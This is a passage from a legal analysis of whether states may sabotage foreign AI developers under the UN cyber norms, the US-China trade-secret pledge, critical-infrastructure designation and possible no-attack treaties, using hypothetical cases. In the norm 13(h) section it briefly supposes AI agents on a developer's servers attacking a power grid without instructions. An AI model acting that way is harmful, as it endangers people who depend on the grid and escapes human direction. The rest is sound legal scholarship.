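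The plea of necessity fails if only the last assumption changes, so that State A is racing Firm B to build the same kind of system and its subsidies are a large part of why Firm B hurried. The evidence of danger is as strong as before, and the erasure may still save many lives, but State A has substantially contributed to the peril. It has therefore committed an internationally wrongful act and owes State B full reparation. If State A refuses to provide it, State B may take proportionate countermeasures.

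## The UN cyber norms: what states have promised about critical infrastructure

One of the eleven UN cyber norms, norm 13(f), is about attacks on critical infrastructure, meaning the assets that a state designates as vital to its society, security or economy. Because of the norm's wording, State B can't use it to object to sabotage without arguing over whether sovereignty is a rule and what coercion means, even though the norm appears to avoid those questions.

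Russia put information security on the UN's agenda in 1998. The General Assembly then set up a series of small expert groups, whose reports needed the agreement of all their members. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026), a history written for UNIDIR, traces the results. In 2010 the experts noted that governments had no shared understanding of the norms for state conduct in this field, and in 2013 they agreed that international law applies to it. In June 2015 experts from twenty states, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, agreed on eleven norms, which appear in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). The General Assembly called on all members, without a vote, to be guided by them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*, the United States had wanted the norm against damaging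 critical infrastructure.

A later expert group explained each norm in 2021 without changing the text. A working group open to every UN member continued the discussion until July 2025, and a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, has replaced it.

### Norm 13(f), clause by clause

Under norm 13(f), a state should not carry out or knowingly support a cyber operation that breaches its international obligations and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs" its use in serving the public. Each of these conditions narrows the norm's scope.

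"Conduct or knowingly support" covers State A's own agencies and its help to others. On this point the norm is broader than the law of attribution, because a government that gives hackers money and tools while knowing what they plan has knowingly supported their break-in, even if it did not control the operation. A government that only lets hackers work from its territory falls under a different norm, 13(c), on due diligence. The activity a state conducts or supports must also use information and communications technologies (ICTs), the UN's term for what most people call cyber, so a missile strike on a data centre (Case 6) is outside the norm.

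The most important words in the norm are "contrary to its obligations under international law", which mean that State A departs from the norm only if it also breaks a binding rule. The 2015 report says that the norms do not "limit or prohibit action that is otherwise consistent with international law", and governments repeated this in 2021 and 2025. That is hard to reconcile with reading the words as a mere reminder, which assumes that every deliberate attack on critical infrastructure is unlawful anyway. The summary at the front of the 2015 report does, however, restate the norm without them.

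Britain and France have therefore endorsed the same wording but can still disagree about whether an operation complies with it. The norm applies only to operations that breach international law. That condition is easy to meet on France's strict view of sovereignty, but Britain would first ask whether the operation was coercive intervention or a use of force. The norm also doesn't cover lawful countermeasures against critical infrastructure or lawful wartime attacks on military objectives.

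The norm therefore has a modest role of its own. A government that unlawfully disables a hospital network has broken a political promise as well as the law, which makes it easier for other governments to condemn the act. The experts of 2021 also encouraged states to adopt policies and laws requiring "comprehensive review and oversight" of their own operations that may affect another state's critical infrastructure or essential services. Before shutting down the cloud site in Case 5, State A's officials should at least find out who else uses it.

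Neither expert group said whether "intentionally damages" covers deleting data, though it certainly covers ruining hardware. Copying model weights neither damages nor impairs anything, so Case 1 is outside the norm. Malicious software that lies dormant in a network is probably outside it too, at least until somebody activates it. According to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*, the United States raised concerns in 2025 about adversaries planting such software in infrastructure, but states did not reach consensus and the final report does not mention the issue. This is a serious gap for an AI developer, since a saboteur may need to be inside the network long before the training run it wants to stop.

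It is also unclear whether "intentionally" applies to the second half of the sentence, on impairing the use and operation of infrastructure. If it does, State A can argue in Case 5 that it meant to stop a training run, not a hospital. If it doesn't, the norm covers the outage whatever State A intended. The 2021 report repeats the wording without settling this. The first reading is perhaps more natural, because "otherwise" suggests that the two halves describe the same kind of act. But even on that reading, as with coercion, State A could hardly call the outage unintended if it knew about the hospital.

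The norm's last words, "to provide services to the public", seem to apply only to its second half. If so, State A could depart from the norm by destroying hardware at a designated site that serves nobody outside the company. If State A instead erased a training run, State B would have to show that the public lost a service, unless lost data counts as damage. An unfinished model provides no such service. The opposing view is that the whole norm is about public services, so ruining the hardware of a purely commercial laboratory might not count either. The 2021 experts gave this view some support when they described critical infrastructure as the backbone of a society's "vital functions, services and activities".

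### Who decides what is critical

United Nations experts wrote in 2021 that each state determines which infrastructure or sectors within its jurisdiction are critical, according to its national priorities and methods of classification. Their examples include health care, energy, water, education, financial services, transport, telecommunications and elections. AI is not among the examples, but the experts added that states may designate other sectors and that leaving a sector off the list does not condone malicious activity against it.

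Governments defended this freedom in 2025. Digital Watch reports that Ghana and Fiji insisted that each state must decide for itself which infrastructure is critical, and that Russia opposed naming particular sectors because a list might imply that one approach suits every state. The final text does not include such a list. Kastelic found that when delegations did name sectors during the talks, they mentioned health, elections, civil aviation and the technical core of the internet.

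A foreign government may not know which infrastructure State B has designated as critical. The 2015 report recommends that states share their views on which categories of infrastructure they consider critical, but nothing obliges them to, and a detailed list would help an attacker. If State B has kept its designation of Firm B secret, State A can fairly say that it did not know.

### Protection, help and hidden functions

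Three other norms bear on AI developers, and they are mostly about what governments should do to prevent or limit attacks.

Under norm 13(g), states should take appropriate measures to protect their own critical infrastructure. If State B designates Firm B as critical infrastructure, other governments can reasonably expect State B to ensure that the company is well defended. Some infrastructure serves countries other than its host, as when Firm B rents computers in State C. For such cases, the 2021 experts suggested that the governments involved encourage cooperation with the owners and operators on security. Poor defences do not give State A any right to attack a data centre, though.

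Under norm 13(h), a state should respond to an appropriate request for help from another state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to a request to mitigate malicious activity coming from its own territory. It need only offer help that is reasonably available and within its capacity, and the experts do not expect it to guarantee a result. In May 2024 the UN launched a directory of national contact points, which governments can use to reach each other during an incident.

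If State A routes its sabotage through servers in State C, State B can ask State C to cut them off, and State C should respond. Asking State A is less promising, but if it flatly refuses to investigate, its refusal might have some value as evidence.

The same norm could help State A if it fears Firm B's technology. If AI agents running on Firm B's servers attack a power grid in State A, State A can ask State B to stop them. State A would have to try something like this anyway before pleading necessity. However, norm (h) refers to "malicious" activity, and there may be no malice on anyone's part if an agent attacks a grid without anybody's instructions. It would be odd for State B to refuse help for that reason, but governments wrote the norm with human attackers in mind.

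Under norm 13(i), states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of ICT supply chains, and should seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and "the use of harmful hidden functions", such as a secret way into a device. The 2021 experts suggested that governments prohibit introducing such functions into products.

This norm fits covert sabotage of AI better than norm 13(f) does, because it applies whether or not the target is critical infrastructure or serves the public, and it does not require the act to break international law. If State A tampers with chips before they reach Firm B, so that they fail after a few months (Case 4), it has used the kind of hidden function that it promised to help prevent. The norm fits the corruption of a public dataset (Case 2) less clearly, because a collection of text may not be an ICT product.

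State A might correctly reply that the general statement about lawful action applies to norm (i) too, so the norm does not forbid tampering with the chips if doing so breaks no binding rule. It might also argue that states need only "seek to prevent" hidden functions, but this argument is weak because a government can hardly claim to be seeking to prevent something while doing it. An off-switch would not be a hidden function if two governments agreed that exported AI chips should include one and told the buyers.

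### What "voluntary" means

Ignoring a voluntary norm breaks no legal obligation, so State B cannot demand reparation or take countermeasures. State B can protest, expel diplomats, impose sanctions that its treaties allow, and ask its allies to do the same. It can do all of this without the norms, but they let it cite a standard that the other government has accepted. During the 2021–2025 talks, several governments described cyber operations in armed conflicts as failures to follow the norms.

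Voluntary norms can sometimes become custom. The International Court of Justice said in its *Nuclear Weapons* opinion that General Assembly resolutions can be evidence of *opinio juris*, the belief that a practice is legally required, depending on their content and the conditions of their adoption. States have endorsed the eleven norms by consensus more than once, but it is difficult to infer that belief when the same states have repeatedly said that the norms create no legal duty. A state can also bind itself by a public declaration, as France did when it announced the end of its atmospheric nuclear tests, but only if it intends to be bound.

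Governments are careful about language that could make the voluntary UN norms look legally binding. In 2025, Russia and Iran resisted tying the use of commercial hacking tools to the UN framework because they thought it might have this effect. Russia is also the leading advocate of a binding treaty, so it objects to making law by repeating voluntary norms rather than to new law as such.

Some norms are closer to becoming customary law than others. Many governments already treat due diligence, the subject of norm 13(c), as a legal duty in cyberspace. Kastelic records that the European Union and Iran do so too, while Portugal describes it as a voluntary expectation. Norm 13(f) would add no new prohibition even if it became custom word for word, because it forbids only what international law already forbids. To create one, states would have to start condemning attacks as unlawful because the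 target was critical infrastructure, without citing another rule that the attacker had broken.

### AI in the final report of 2025

The working group adopted its last report by consensus on 11 July 2025. The *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025) records that states "underscored the need to ensure the safety and security" of AI systems and of the data used to train them. It also records their concern that data centres and cloud services are increasingly vulnerable to malicious activity that could have widespread consequences.

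These statements help State B because they show that governments see AI systems and training data as needing protection. But they appear in the chapter on threats, and the chapter on norms does not mention AI. The statements also contain no promise to leave another country's training data alone. The word "safety" could even help State A slightly, because a government that had sabotaged a reckless project might say it was acting on a need that every state had recognised. However, the report does not make anyone responsible for making other countries' AI safe.

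The negotiators shortened the paragraph on AI before adopting it. Many developing countries wanted more attention to the risks of new technology, while the United States and Israel warned that too much would overshadow the benefits. Britain, Canada, Malaysia, Qatar and Fiji supported naming particular kinds of infrastructure in the report, including data centres. Russia, Israel and the United States wanted to streamline or remove such references, even though the United States has so many data centres to protect. The report kept the reference to data centres.

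### The new norms and the treaty that failed

Governments spoke about norms more than 800 times in the working group's eleven sessions, according to Kastelic, but agreed on no new ones. Algeria, South Africa and Bangladesh were among the states that proposed norms in response to new threats, including some on AI. China and Vietnam also wanted additions to keep up with technology. Iran and Cuba objected that the 2015 group had been too small to make norms for everybody.

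Russia wanted a treaty, arguing that voluntary norms benefit the states with the most advanced capabilities. It submitted an outline of a UN convention on information security, co-sponsored by Belarus, Cuba, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela. Pakistan and Iran also supported a binding instrument. Canada, Germany, Estonia, Poland and the United States strongly opposed a treaty and replied that the real problem was poor compliance with what states had already agreed.

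Both arguments have some merit. A powerful state can ignore a voluntary norm with few consequences, but a government that secretly breaks its present obligations could secretly break a treaty too. For AI sabotage, a treaty would help most by settling disputed points, such as whether erasing data violates sovereignty. Russia's proposal probably would not have gained agreement on anything so specific.

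A third group, including Singapore, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, saw no need to choose between carrying out existing norms and writing new ones. The final report adopts this position in principle. It accepts that new norms could develop over time and notes the possibility of additional binding obligations, but it recommends only that states continue their discussions. The report does not adopt even a voluntary checklist for carrying out the existing norms, because Russia and Iran opposed it. European governments, Australia and South Korea had supported the sentence on when a cyber operation becomes a use of force, but Russia, Iran and Cuba had it removed.

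### The Global Mechanism

The new permanent body held its organisational session on 30 and 31 March 2026. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* describes a dispute over who would lead its two thematic groups, one on specific security challenges and one on helping states build capacity. The chair wanted to appoint the leaders herself, while Russia, supported by China, Iran and others, wanted every member state to approve them. Germany, France, Britain and other Western delegations suggested that the groups start with ransomware and critical infrastructure, but the session ended without a decision.

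The chair had her group leaders in place by the first full meeting, held from 20 to 24 July 2026, and delegations spent part of that week on norms and international law, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. The old disagreement returned at once. *Всемирный механизм в действии*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that Russia and several other countries wanted any new rules to be legally binding, while most Western states, led by the United States, insisted on voluntary ones.

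Two statements from that week bear on AI companies. Russia asked the new body to discuss what it called the militarisation of the private sector. It complained that the largest technology developers present themselves as neutral businesses while working as contractors for their home countries' armed forces and intelligence services. Several AI developers have defence contracts, and a government that wanted to sabotage one might use this complaint to argue that the company is not civilian. In peacetime that argument could easily backfire, since close military ties also strengthen State B's complaint.

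China presented a position paper on governing cyberspace in the age of AI. According to 24 Chasa's *Китай представи документ за глобално управление на киберпространството пред ООН*, a Bulgarian news report, the paper asserts that every state has the right to choose its own AI products and its own path for developing AI, without pressure to take sides. This is very close to saying that AI policy belongs to the domaine réservé, the matters that the ban on intervention protects. If China sabotaged a foreign AI project, the victim could cite the paper against it, but would still have to prove coercion.

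Outside experts will have trouble influencing the talks. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026) reported in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* that, before the July meeting, governments had blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part by objecting to them. Russia alone objected to 43, including some cybersecurity companies. The thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026.

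### The American and Chinese pledge on trade secrets

During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015, the United States and China separately promised each other that their governments would not "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets, confidential business information or other intellectual property in order to give companies or industries a competitive advantage. Like the UN norms, the pledge is a political commitment, not a treaty. Unlike norm 13(f), it depends on the operation's purpose and applies even if the operation is not otherwise unlawful.

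The American government wanted to distinguish stealing secrets for companies from stealing them for national security, because it did the latter itself and did not intend to stop. The pledge does not restrict theft for national security.

The pledge has a mixed record. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in successful intrusions by groups it believed were based in China, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye noted other possible causes, including changes in the Chinese military and the American indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014. In December 2018 the United States charged two men whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long campaign against technology companies and their customers, and American officials said that China had broken its promise. China denied this. The pledge may have reduced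 commercial theft for a year or two, or it may have only formalized a reduction that was already under way.

Model weights are almost certainly confidential business information, so the pledge, like the G20 declaration, rules out copying them to help a state's own companies, but not copying them for military use or to find out whether a model is dangerous.

National security and commercial purposes are harder to separate for AI than for most trade secrets. A stolen wind turbine design is mainly useful to a turbine maker, but one AI model can plan military logistics, write software and answer customers' questions. Armed forces also depend on private developers. If an agency takes a model's weights for national security and gives them to a commercial laboratory to adapt, the laboratory gains an advantage even if the agency did not care about its profits. The agency could say this was only a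 side effect, but the victim's government would have good reason to doubt it, especially if the laboratory's next commercial product was much better.

A government that wanted only to assess the danger could make that claim more credible by keeping the weights away from industry. Publishing them, perhaps to stop one country from monopolising the technology, would be much harder to defend, because all of the victim's competitors could then use them.

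The pledge does not cover sabotage, because erasing a training run or ruining the hardware is not theft. An agency that destroyed a foreign developer's model purely to help a company at home would not break the pledge, even though it would be acting for the purpose the pledge condemns.

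## Whether classing AI developers as critical infrastructure would forbid sabotage

Each state draws up its own list of critical infrastructure, and under norm 13(f) other states should not unlawfully damage what is on it. A government that fears sabotage might hope to protect its AI developers by listing them. Several governments have already listed data centres, and some American groups want the US government to list AI developers too. Listing would bring the companies practical help, but it would change what foreign states may lawfully do much less than one might expect.

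### What governments have listed

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. Van Benthem notes in EJIL: Talk! that Britain also plans to class them as essential services, and that such designations oblige operators to reduce risks and report incidents. The bill the government introduced in November 2025 to make this change covers data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. The largest training clusters use far more than that, so the bill would cover them whatever their owners were training.

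The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2 (2022), has no separate category for AI developers, but it places cloud and data-centre providers in its "sectors of high criticality". Its preamble leaves out data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. A developer that rents computing power therefore relies on infrastructure the directive covers, while one that trains only on its own machines might fall outside it.

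China's regulations on critical information infrastructure took effect in September 2021. They cover important systems in fields such as communications, energy, finance and the defence industry, if their destruction, loss of function or leaked data could seriously endanger national security or the public interest. Leaked data could include stolen model weights, which norm 13(f) does not cover. Regulators in each field decide which systems qualify and notify the operators, but China does not publish the results. A Chinese AI developer may already have this status without any foreign government knowing.

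The United States recognises sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology. Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes a system based on presidential directives and voluntary partnerships with industry. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 did not add an AI sector. Kurosaki reads the order as telling agencies to defend AI systems as critical national infrastructure, but the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives priority to the government's own military and civilian systems. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* describes the AI industry and critical infrastructure operators as separate participants in a new scheme for finding and fixing software flaws. The order also creates the label "covered frontier model" for models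 with strong hacking abilities, which marks them as a possible danger but does not imply that the public depends on their developers.

Two American groups proposed a new critical infrastructure sector for AI. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), published in June, recommended making AI data centres the seventeenth sector. It argued that data centres fall under several sectors with different regulators, so no agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on one. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* proposed a much wider sector covering AI developers, their models and weights, data centres, specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

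The government gives designated sectors priority and often provides them with free incident response, security software and threat intelligence, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026). Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that he expects at least the most advanced models to gain this status one day, perhaps within an existing sector, and that the space and cloud industries have also asked for it. The status might also bring burdens, since Americans for Responsible Innovation wants AI companies to be required to report incidents (Justice, *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*).

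By early December 2026 the US government had not announced a critical infrastructure sector for AI. The White House published *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) on 25 November. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* reports that the plan reorganises White House cyber teams and adds staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but mentions no new sector. A government statement of 2 December, quoted in The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026), lists AI developers, cloud companies and chip makers separately from "our critical infrastructure providers".

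The policy could still change. On 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. But being classed as a critical sector may matter less by then. CISA's acting director has said the agency is moving away from broad sectors towards the particular systems that adversaries are most likely to attack, as GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports. Even if AI had become a sector, Firm B would then need the agency to regard Firm B's own systems as critical.

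### Data centres, AI services and developers

American law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital" that their incapacity or destruction would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. A data centre that runs banking and hospital systems can meet this test regardless of any AI work done there. Designating the data centre protects the building and everything in it, including any experiments Firm B runs there.

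AI services already in use can also meet the test. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They compare a bank, where a failed model might produce a needless fraud alert, with an electric or water utility, where a failed control system might leave people without power or water. How much the public depends on a service matters more than how many people use it. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a survey in which 64 per cent of federal employees said they used AI at least several times a week, but someone who drafts emails with a chatbot can still write them without it. The American Security Project provides better evidence of dependence, counting more than 440 government uses in which an AI system's output is the main basis for decisions with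 significant effects on citizens or national security.

The developer itself is the hardest to classify as critical infrastructure. Suppose a hospital uses Firm B's current model to read scans. If State A erases the training run for Firm B's next model, the hospital can keep using the current one. Safety-motivated sabotage will usually target models still in development, which the public does not yet depend on.

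Americans for Responsible Innovation would class AI developers as critical infrastructure because other sectors rely on models built by a handful of companies, so a weakness in one model can spread widely. That is a good reason to protect released models from tampering, but a weaker one to protect an experiment whose results nobody uses yet. Designating the whole company would still cover both.

### The argument that designation forbids sabotage

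Suppose State B designates Firm B as critical infrastructure and State A then sabotages it. State B's argument would have four premises:

1. Firm B is critical infrastructure.
2. The operation intentionally damages Firm B or impairs its service to the public.
3. The operation is contrary to State A's obligations under international law.
4. Norm 13(f) binds State A.

State B can make the first premise true on its own, because the UN experts let each state decide which sectors are critical. The norm gives State A no procedure for challenging the designation, even if it thinks calling a chatbot company critical is absurd.

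The premise about damage depends on the facts. Because it is unsettled whether lost data counts as damage, State B would want to show that erasing a training run deprived the public of a service. A cluster that only trains models may not provide one. A cluster that also runs an older model for customers does serve the public, but State A might stop only the training. State B could reply that the future model would have served millions of people, but the norm concerns the "use and operation" of infrastructure to provide services, and it is a stretch to apply those words to a service that does not exist yet.

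A good motive would not exempt State A from the norm. "Intentionally" refers to whether State A meant to do the damage, not why. If State A deliberately ruined Firm B's processors out of a sincere wish to prevent a catastrophe, the damage would still be intentional, and the norm has no exception for sabotage that makes the world safer.

The argument fails on the illegality premise, because the norm applies only if State B can show that the operation broke a binding rule. An operation that broke such a rule was already unlawful, so designating the target as critical infrastructure makes no difference to whether the sabotage was lawful.

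Suppose State A takes the British view of sovereignty and erases a training run at a company that State B has placed at the top of its critical infrastructure list. State B argues that the erasure is unlawful because it violates the norm. State A replies that the norm covers only operations that are unlawful for another reason. State B cannot cite the company's status as critical infrastructure as that reason without arguing in a circle, so it has to return to the disputes about sovereignty and coercion that it hoped to avoid.

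The argument wrongly assumes that the norm binds State A, and it would still fail if the norm became binding. Sabotage that breached the norm would then be unlawful on two grounds instead of one, which might make State B's complaint more serious, but otherwise lawful sabotage would remain lawful.

### Whether custom has a separate rule

State B could avoid the circular argument if customary law prohibited attacks on critical infrastructure as such. CCDCOE's Cyber Law Toolkit examines this possibility in its power-grid scenario, where one state's intelligence service causes a long blackout in another without physical damage. A government-owned company runs the grid, which national law designates as critical infrastructure. Technicians have to travel to each site to restore power by hand, while the government sends generators to the worst-affected residents.

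The Toolkit concludes that no separate rule has emerged, for three reasons. States often conduct cyber operations against critical infrastructure, and other states have mostly not condemned them in specific terms. The 2015 experts proposed voluntary norms, so their report is not a statement of custom. Norm 13(f) also implies that some operations against critical infrastructure are lawful, because it uses "should" and covers only conduct that breaches another obligation.

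The Toolkit's point about missing condemnations is the weakest of these, because its evidence dates mostly from 2015 to 2017 and governments have since become more willing to protest. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled satellite modems across Europe and cut remote contact with thousands of German wind turbines. The EU publicly blamed Russia and called the attack irresponsible and contrary to what all UN members expected of one another. That condemnation was specific, but it appealed to shared expectations of responsible behaviour rather than to a legal rule protecting critical infrastructure. It suggests that governments care about the norm, but it is only weak evidence that they consider it law.

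A customary rule also could not easily rely on national lists. If every state had a legal duty to leave alone whatever another state called critical, each government could create new duties for all the others by editing a document, perhaps a secret one, and states are unlikely to accept that. A rule that protected hospitals or power grids, which every state recognises as vital, would be more likely to become custom, but it would not cover Firm B's training run.

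The Toolkit's analysis of the other rules also shows that a designation has little effect by itself. The Toolkit considers the blackout's effects and purpose to decide whether it was a use of force, an intervention or a violation of sovereignty, and does not rely on the grid company's legal status.

### What designation could change indirectly

Van Benthem is more open to the idea that designation has legal effects. She writes in EJIL: Talk! that treating AI tools and infrastructure as critical, or as an essential service, "may affect the application of obligations deriving from state sovereignty". This is compatible with the Toolkit's conclusion, because designation might influence how lawyers apply existing prohibitions without creating a new one.

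Classing an AI developer as critical infrastructure could help show that sabotaging it is unlawful, by providing evidence that the harm is serious. Kurosaki discusses a view, which he attributes to the legal scholar Luke Chircop, that a cyber operation violates sovereignty if it does more than trivial harm. Kurosaki argues that a state's decision to put export controls on model weights for national security reasons is at least evidence that losing them is not trivial. Designating the developer would support the same inference, especially if State B did it long before the dispute. The evidence can also count against State B. If a government imposes a control and then lifts it, as the United States did with its rule on weights in May 2025, others can argue that it no longer considers the loss so serious.

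Designation is less useful under the more common effects-based view, because that view requires a particular kind of harm. Copying Firm B's model weights leaves its computers working, however important State B considers the weights. Some governments do take the target's role into account. The Czech Republic, for example, says that disrupting infrastructure can violate sovereignty if it has a significant impact on national security, the economy or public health. But this test depends on the actual impact, and designation shows only that the government expected one.

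State B might also argue that designation turns Firm B's work into a governmental function. That argument is weak, because banks and water companies are critical in most countries and are still businesses. The government's own actions under the designation are more relevant. On one view that the Toolkit reports, the blackout infringed sovereignty partly because the government had to spend effort on relief, which left it less free to conduct its own affairs. State B could argue something similar if it runs an emergency service for designated AI companies and sabotage forces it to move hospital systems to other computers. It would not have this argument if the company restored its own files.

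Designation could help prove coercion by showing that State B had made a decision about AI policy and that State A knew of it. State A would then find it harder to claim that it did not know a training run mattered to the government. But State A could know this without intending to control the government's choices, so State B would still have to prove coercion on one of the two readings.

Designation has its clearest legal role in answering a plea of necessity, which fails if the sabotage seriously impairs State B's essential interests. Germany's 2021 paper says that protecting certain critical infrastructures may be an essential interest, depending on how much they matter to the state as a whole. State B could cite its designation as evidence of such an interest, but this would not be conclusive, because the International Law Commission says that whether an interest is essential depends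 on all the circumstances and cannot be settled in advance. State A could respond that losing the run might not stop any service.

State A can use its own list in the same way. If AI agents running on Firm B's computers threaten a power grid that State A has long designated as critical, the designation helps to show that State A is protecting an essential interest. It doesn't help to show that the danger is imminent, or that sabotage is the only way to avert it.

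The political effect may be larger than any of these legal ones. By publicly designating Firm B as critical infrastructure, State B warns other governments that it will treat sabotage of the firm as a national matter, and gives its allies a reason to join a protest or impose sanctions. The designation also restrains State B, which will look hypocritical if its agencies are caught sabotaging a foreign AI developer, even if both the designation and the sabotage were lawful. A state that builds advanced AI and worries about its rivals might therefore have a reason to keep its list of critical infrastructure vague.

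### Working through Cases 3 and 5

In Case 3, State A erases a training run without damaging any machines. If the developer is not classed as critical infrastructure, whether the erasure is unlawful depends mainly on which view of sovereignty applies, because such an act is probably not a use of force and is seldom a prohibited intervention.

Designating Firm B as critical infrastructure does not change that. State B can now cite norm 13(f), but even if its case meets the norm's other conditions, it gains only a second complaint, based on a non-binding norm. If State A pleads necessity, State B can cite the designation in reply, but its argument would be much stronger if a public body had already switched off its old system and was waiting for the new model.

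In Case 5, State A shuts down a cloud site to stop a training run, and banks and hospitals lose their computers. State B probably doesn't need to designate Firm B or the site to cite the norm. The UN experts included health care and financial services among their examples of critical infrastructure, and State B has very likely listed both. The outage impairs those services whether or not the site itself is designated.

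Designating the cloud site would still help in two ways. If the list is public, State A cannot easily claim that it didn't know the site served customers other than Firm B, which matters if the norm or the ban on intervention requires intent. Designation may also have required the operator to prepare for failures, so the hospitals might recover sooner, though less severe harm would slightly weaken State B's legal claim.

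So designation adds little in Case 5, because the hospitals already count as critical infrastructure, and little in Case 3, because the training run would still provide no public service. It would make the most difference in a case between the two, such as sabotage of a released model that many companies rely on but that no existing sector clearly covers.

### Lists without limits, and shelter for reckless projects

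A common objection to using designation as protection is that a state could designate anything, including a chatbot company, a weapons laboratory or a politically connected firm. As long as norm 13(f) covers only operations that are already unlawful, an unjustified designation does little harm to other states. If governments removed the requirement that the operation already be unlawful, they would also have to limit what states can designate. They could agree on categories, or require a state to explain which public service would fail without the company.

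Long lists of critical infrastructure also create a problem at home. If every large industry has special status, officials cannot give any of them priority, which may be part of the reason CISA now talks about particular systems. Other states would have the same problem deciding which attacks deserved a strong response.

A more serious objection is that protection could shelter a dangerous project. Suppose Firm B ignores its own safety tests, and State B designates it critical infrastructure partly to discourage interference. An effective ban on sabotage would be more troubling the stronger State A's evidence of danger was. Firm B might also invite a hospital to use some of its training cluster, so that nobody could stop the training without harming patients.

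An operation excused by a valid plea of necessity is probably not "contrary to" State A's obligations as the present norm uses the phrase, so the norm would not forbid it. That reference to obligations also stops the norm from adding anything to the law. A drafter who deleted it to create a real prohibition would also remove the norm's own allowance for emergencies, and would have to decide whether to write a new one.

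Supporters of the classification can reply that governments are poor judges of their rivals' projects. A state that is losing an AI race has an incentive to conclude that the leader is reckless. Its sabotage may also damage the wrong systems, or push the developer to work faster and in secret. These are good reasons not to let each government decide for itself, but they don't show that nobody should be able to stop a dangerous project. Drafters would need to forbid unilateral sabotage without shielding every project from outside scrutiny.

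### Drafting a stronger promise

The easiest step would be for UN members to name AI services and data centres as examples of critical infrastructure in their next report, though governments that oppose such lists might still object. The norm against damaging critical infrastructure would still cover only operations that already breach international law, and the change would mainly help states that want to protest.

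A second option is for states to promise not to disrupt certain essential services by cyber means, whoever the intended target is and even if no other rule forbids the operation. The promise could name hospitals, emergency services, water and electricity. A state would break it by shutting down a cloud site when it knew, or should have known, that this would stop one of those services. Most governments could probably accept this more easily than a promise about AI, because it protects people whom few states would admit to targeting. It would cover Case 5 but not Case 3.

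A government that wants to protect AI projects themselves would need something closer to the agreement India and Pakistan signed on 31 December 1988. Each promised not to undertake, encourage or take part in any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. The agreement is a binding treaty, in force since January 1991. It bans such attacks whether or not another rule forbids them, and it makes no exception for good motives. The two governments have exchanged the locations of the covered sites every 1 January since 1992, through several crises, including in January 2026 after the fighting of May 2025.

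The agreement is encouraging because two hostile governments with little trust in each other have followed its procedure for more than thirty years. It is harder to tell how much the agreement has restrained them, because both have nuclear weapons and would have strong reasons not to bomb each other's reactors without it. The agreement also has no inspectors, and each side reportedly suspected the other of leaving a site off its first list.

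An AI version would need to define "damage" and specify whether it includes erased data, corrupted training sets and stolen weights. An annual list of locations might soon be out of date, because developers can move a training run to another data centre or country, unlike a reactor. Publishing the locations would also help saboteurs. Breaches would be harder to detect than the bombing of a reactor, because a quietly corrupted model may look like one that trained poorly for ordinary reasons.

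The reasons for restraint also differ. Bombing a working reactor can spread radiation across a border and harm the attacker's own population, so a no-attack agreement protects both countries. Stopping a training run releases no radiation, and if the project is dangerous, the harm comes from letting it finish. In that case, a promise not to interfere could increase the danger to everyone.

This is the main argument for making protection conditional on inspection. Under such a treaty, State B would declare its large training runs and admit inspectors to check them against agreed safety limits. Other states would promise not to sabotage any run that passed. If the inspectors found a serious breach, State B would have to pause the run, and a body that neither State A nor State B controlled would have to rule quickly. State B could also consent in advance to a specified form of outside shutdown,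 to be used if it refused to pause.

| Option | Erased training run (Case 3) | Shared cloud site (Case 5) | A reckless project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name AI as an example under norm 13(f) | Forbidden only if already unlawful | Forbidden only if already unlawful | No new protection |
| Ban disruption of essential services | Not covered | Covered | Protected only if it shares a site with such a service |
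| No-attack treaty on the Indian and Pakistani model | Covered if "damage" includes data | Covered if the site is on the list | Protected |
| No-attack treaty with inspection | Covered while the project passes inspection | Covered while the project passes inspection | Loses the treaty's protection |

The conditional treaty would give developers a reason to accept scrutiny, and would give worried governments information they now get mostly by spying. In practice, though, inspectors would see valuable trade secrets, experts disagree about which safety tests are meaningful, and a state with a large lead might not want to show how large it was. The treaty would also have to state that a project that failed inspection would lose only the extra protection. Otherwise State A might treat a missed deadline or a refused visit as permission to bomb the building.

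Inspection would not guarantee that rivals kept their promise either. Iraq had accepted international safeguards when Israel bombed Osirak in 1981, and the Security Council noted in its resolution that inspectors had found them satisfactorily applied. The inspections helped Iraq win the legal and political argument but did not prevent the attack, because Israel did not trust them. An AI treaty would need inspectors whose findings State A believed even when it expected to lose the race.
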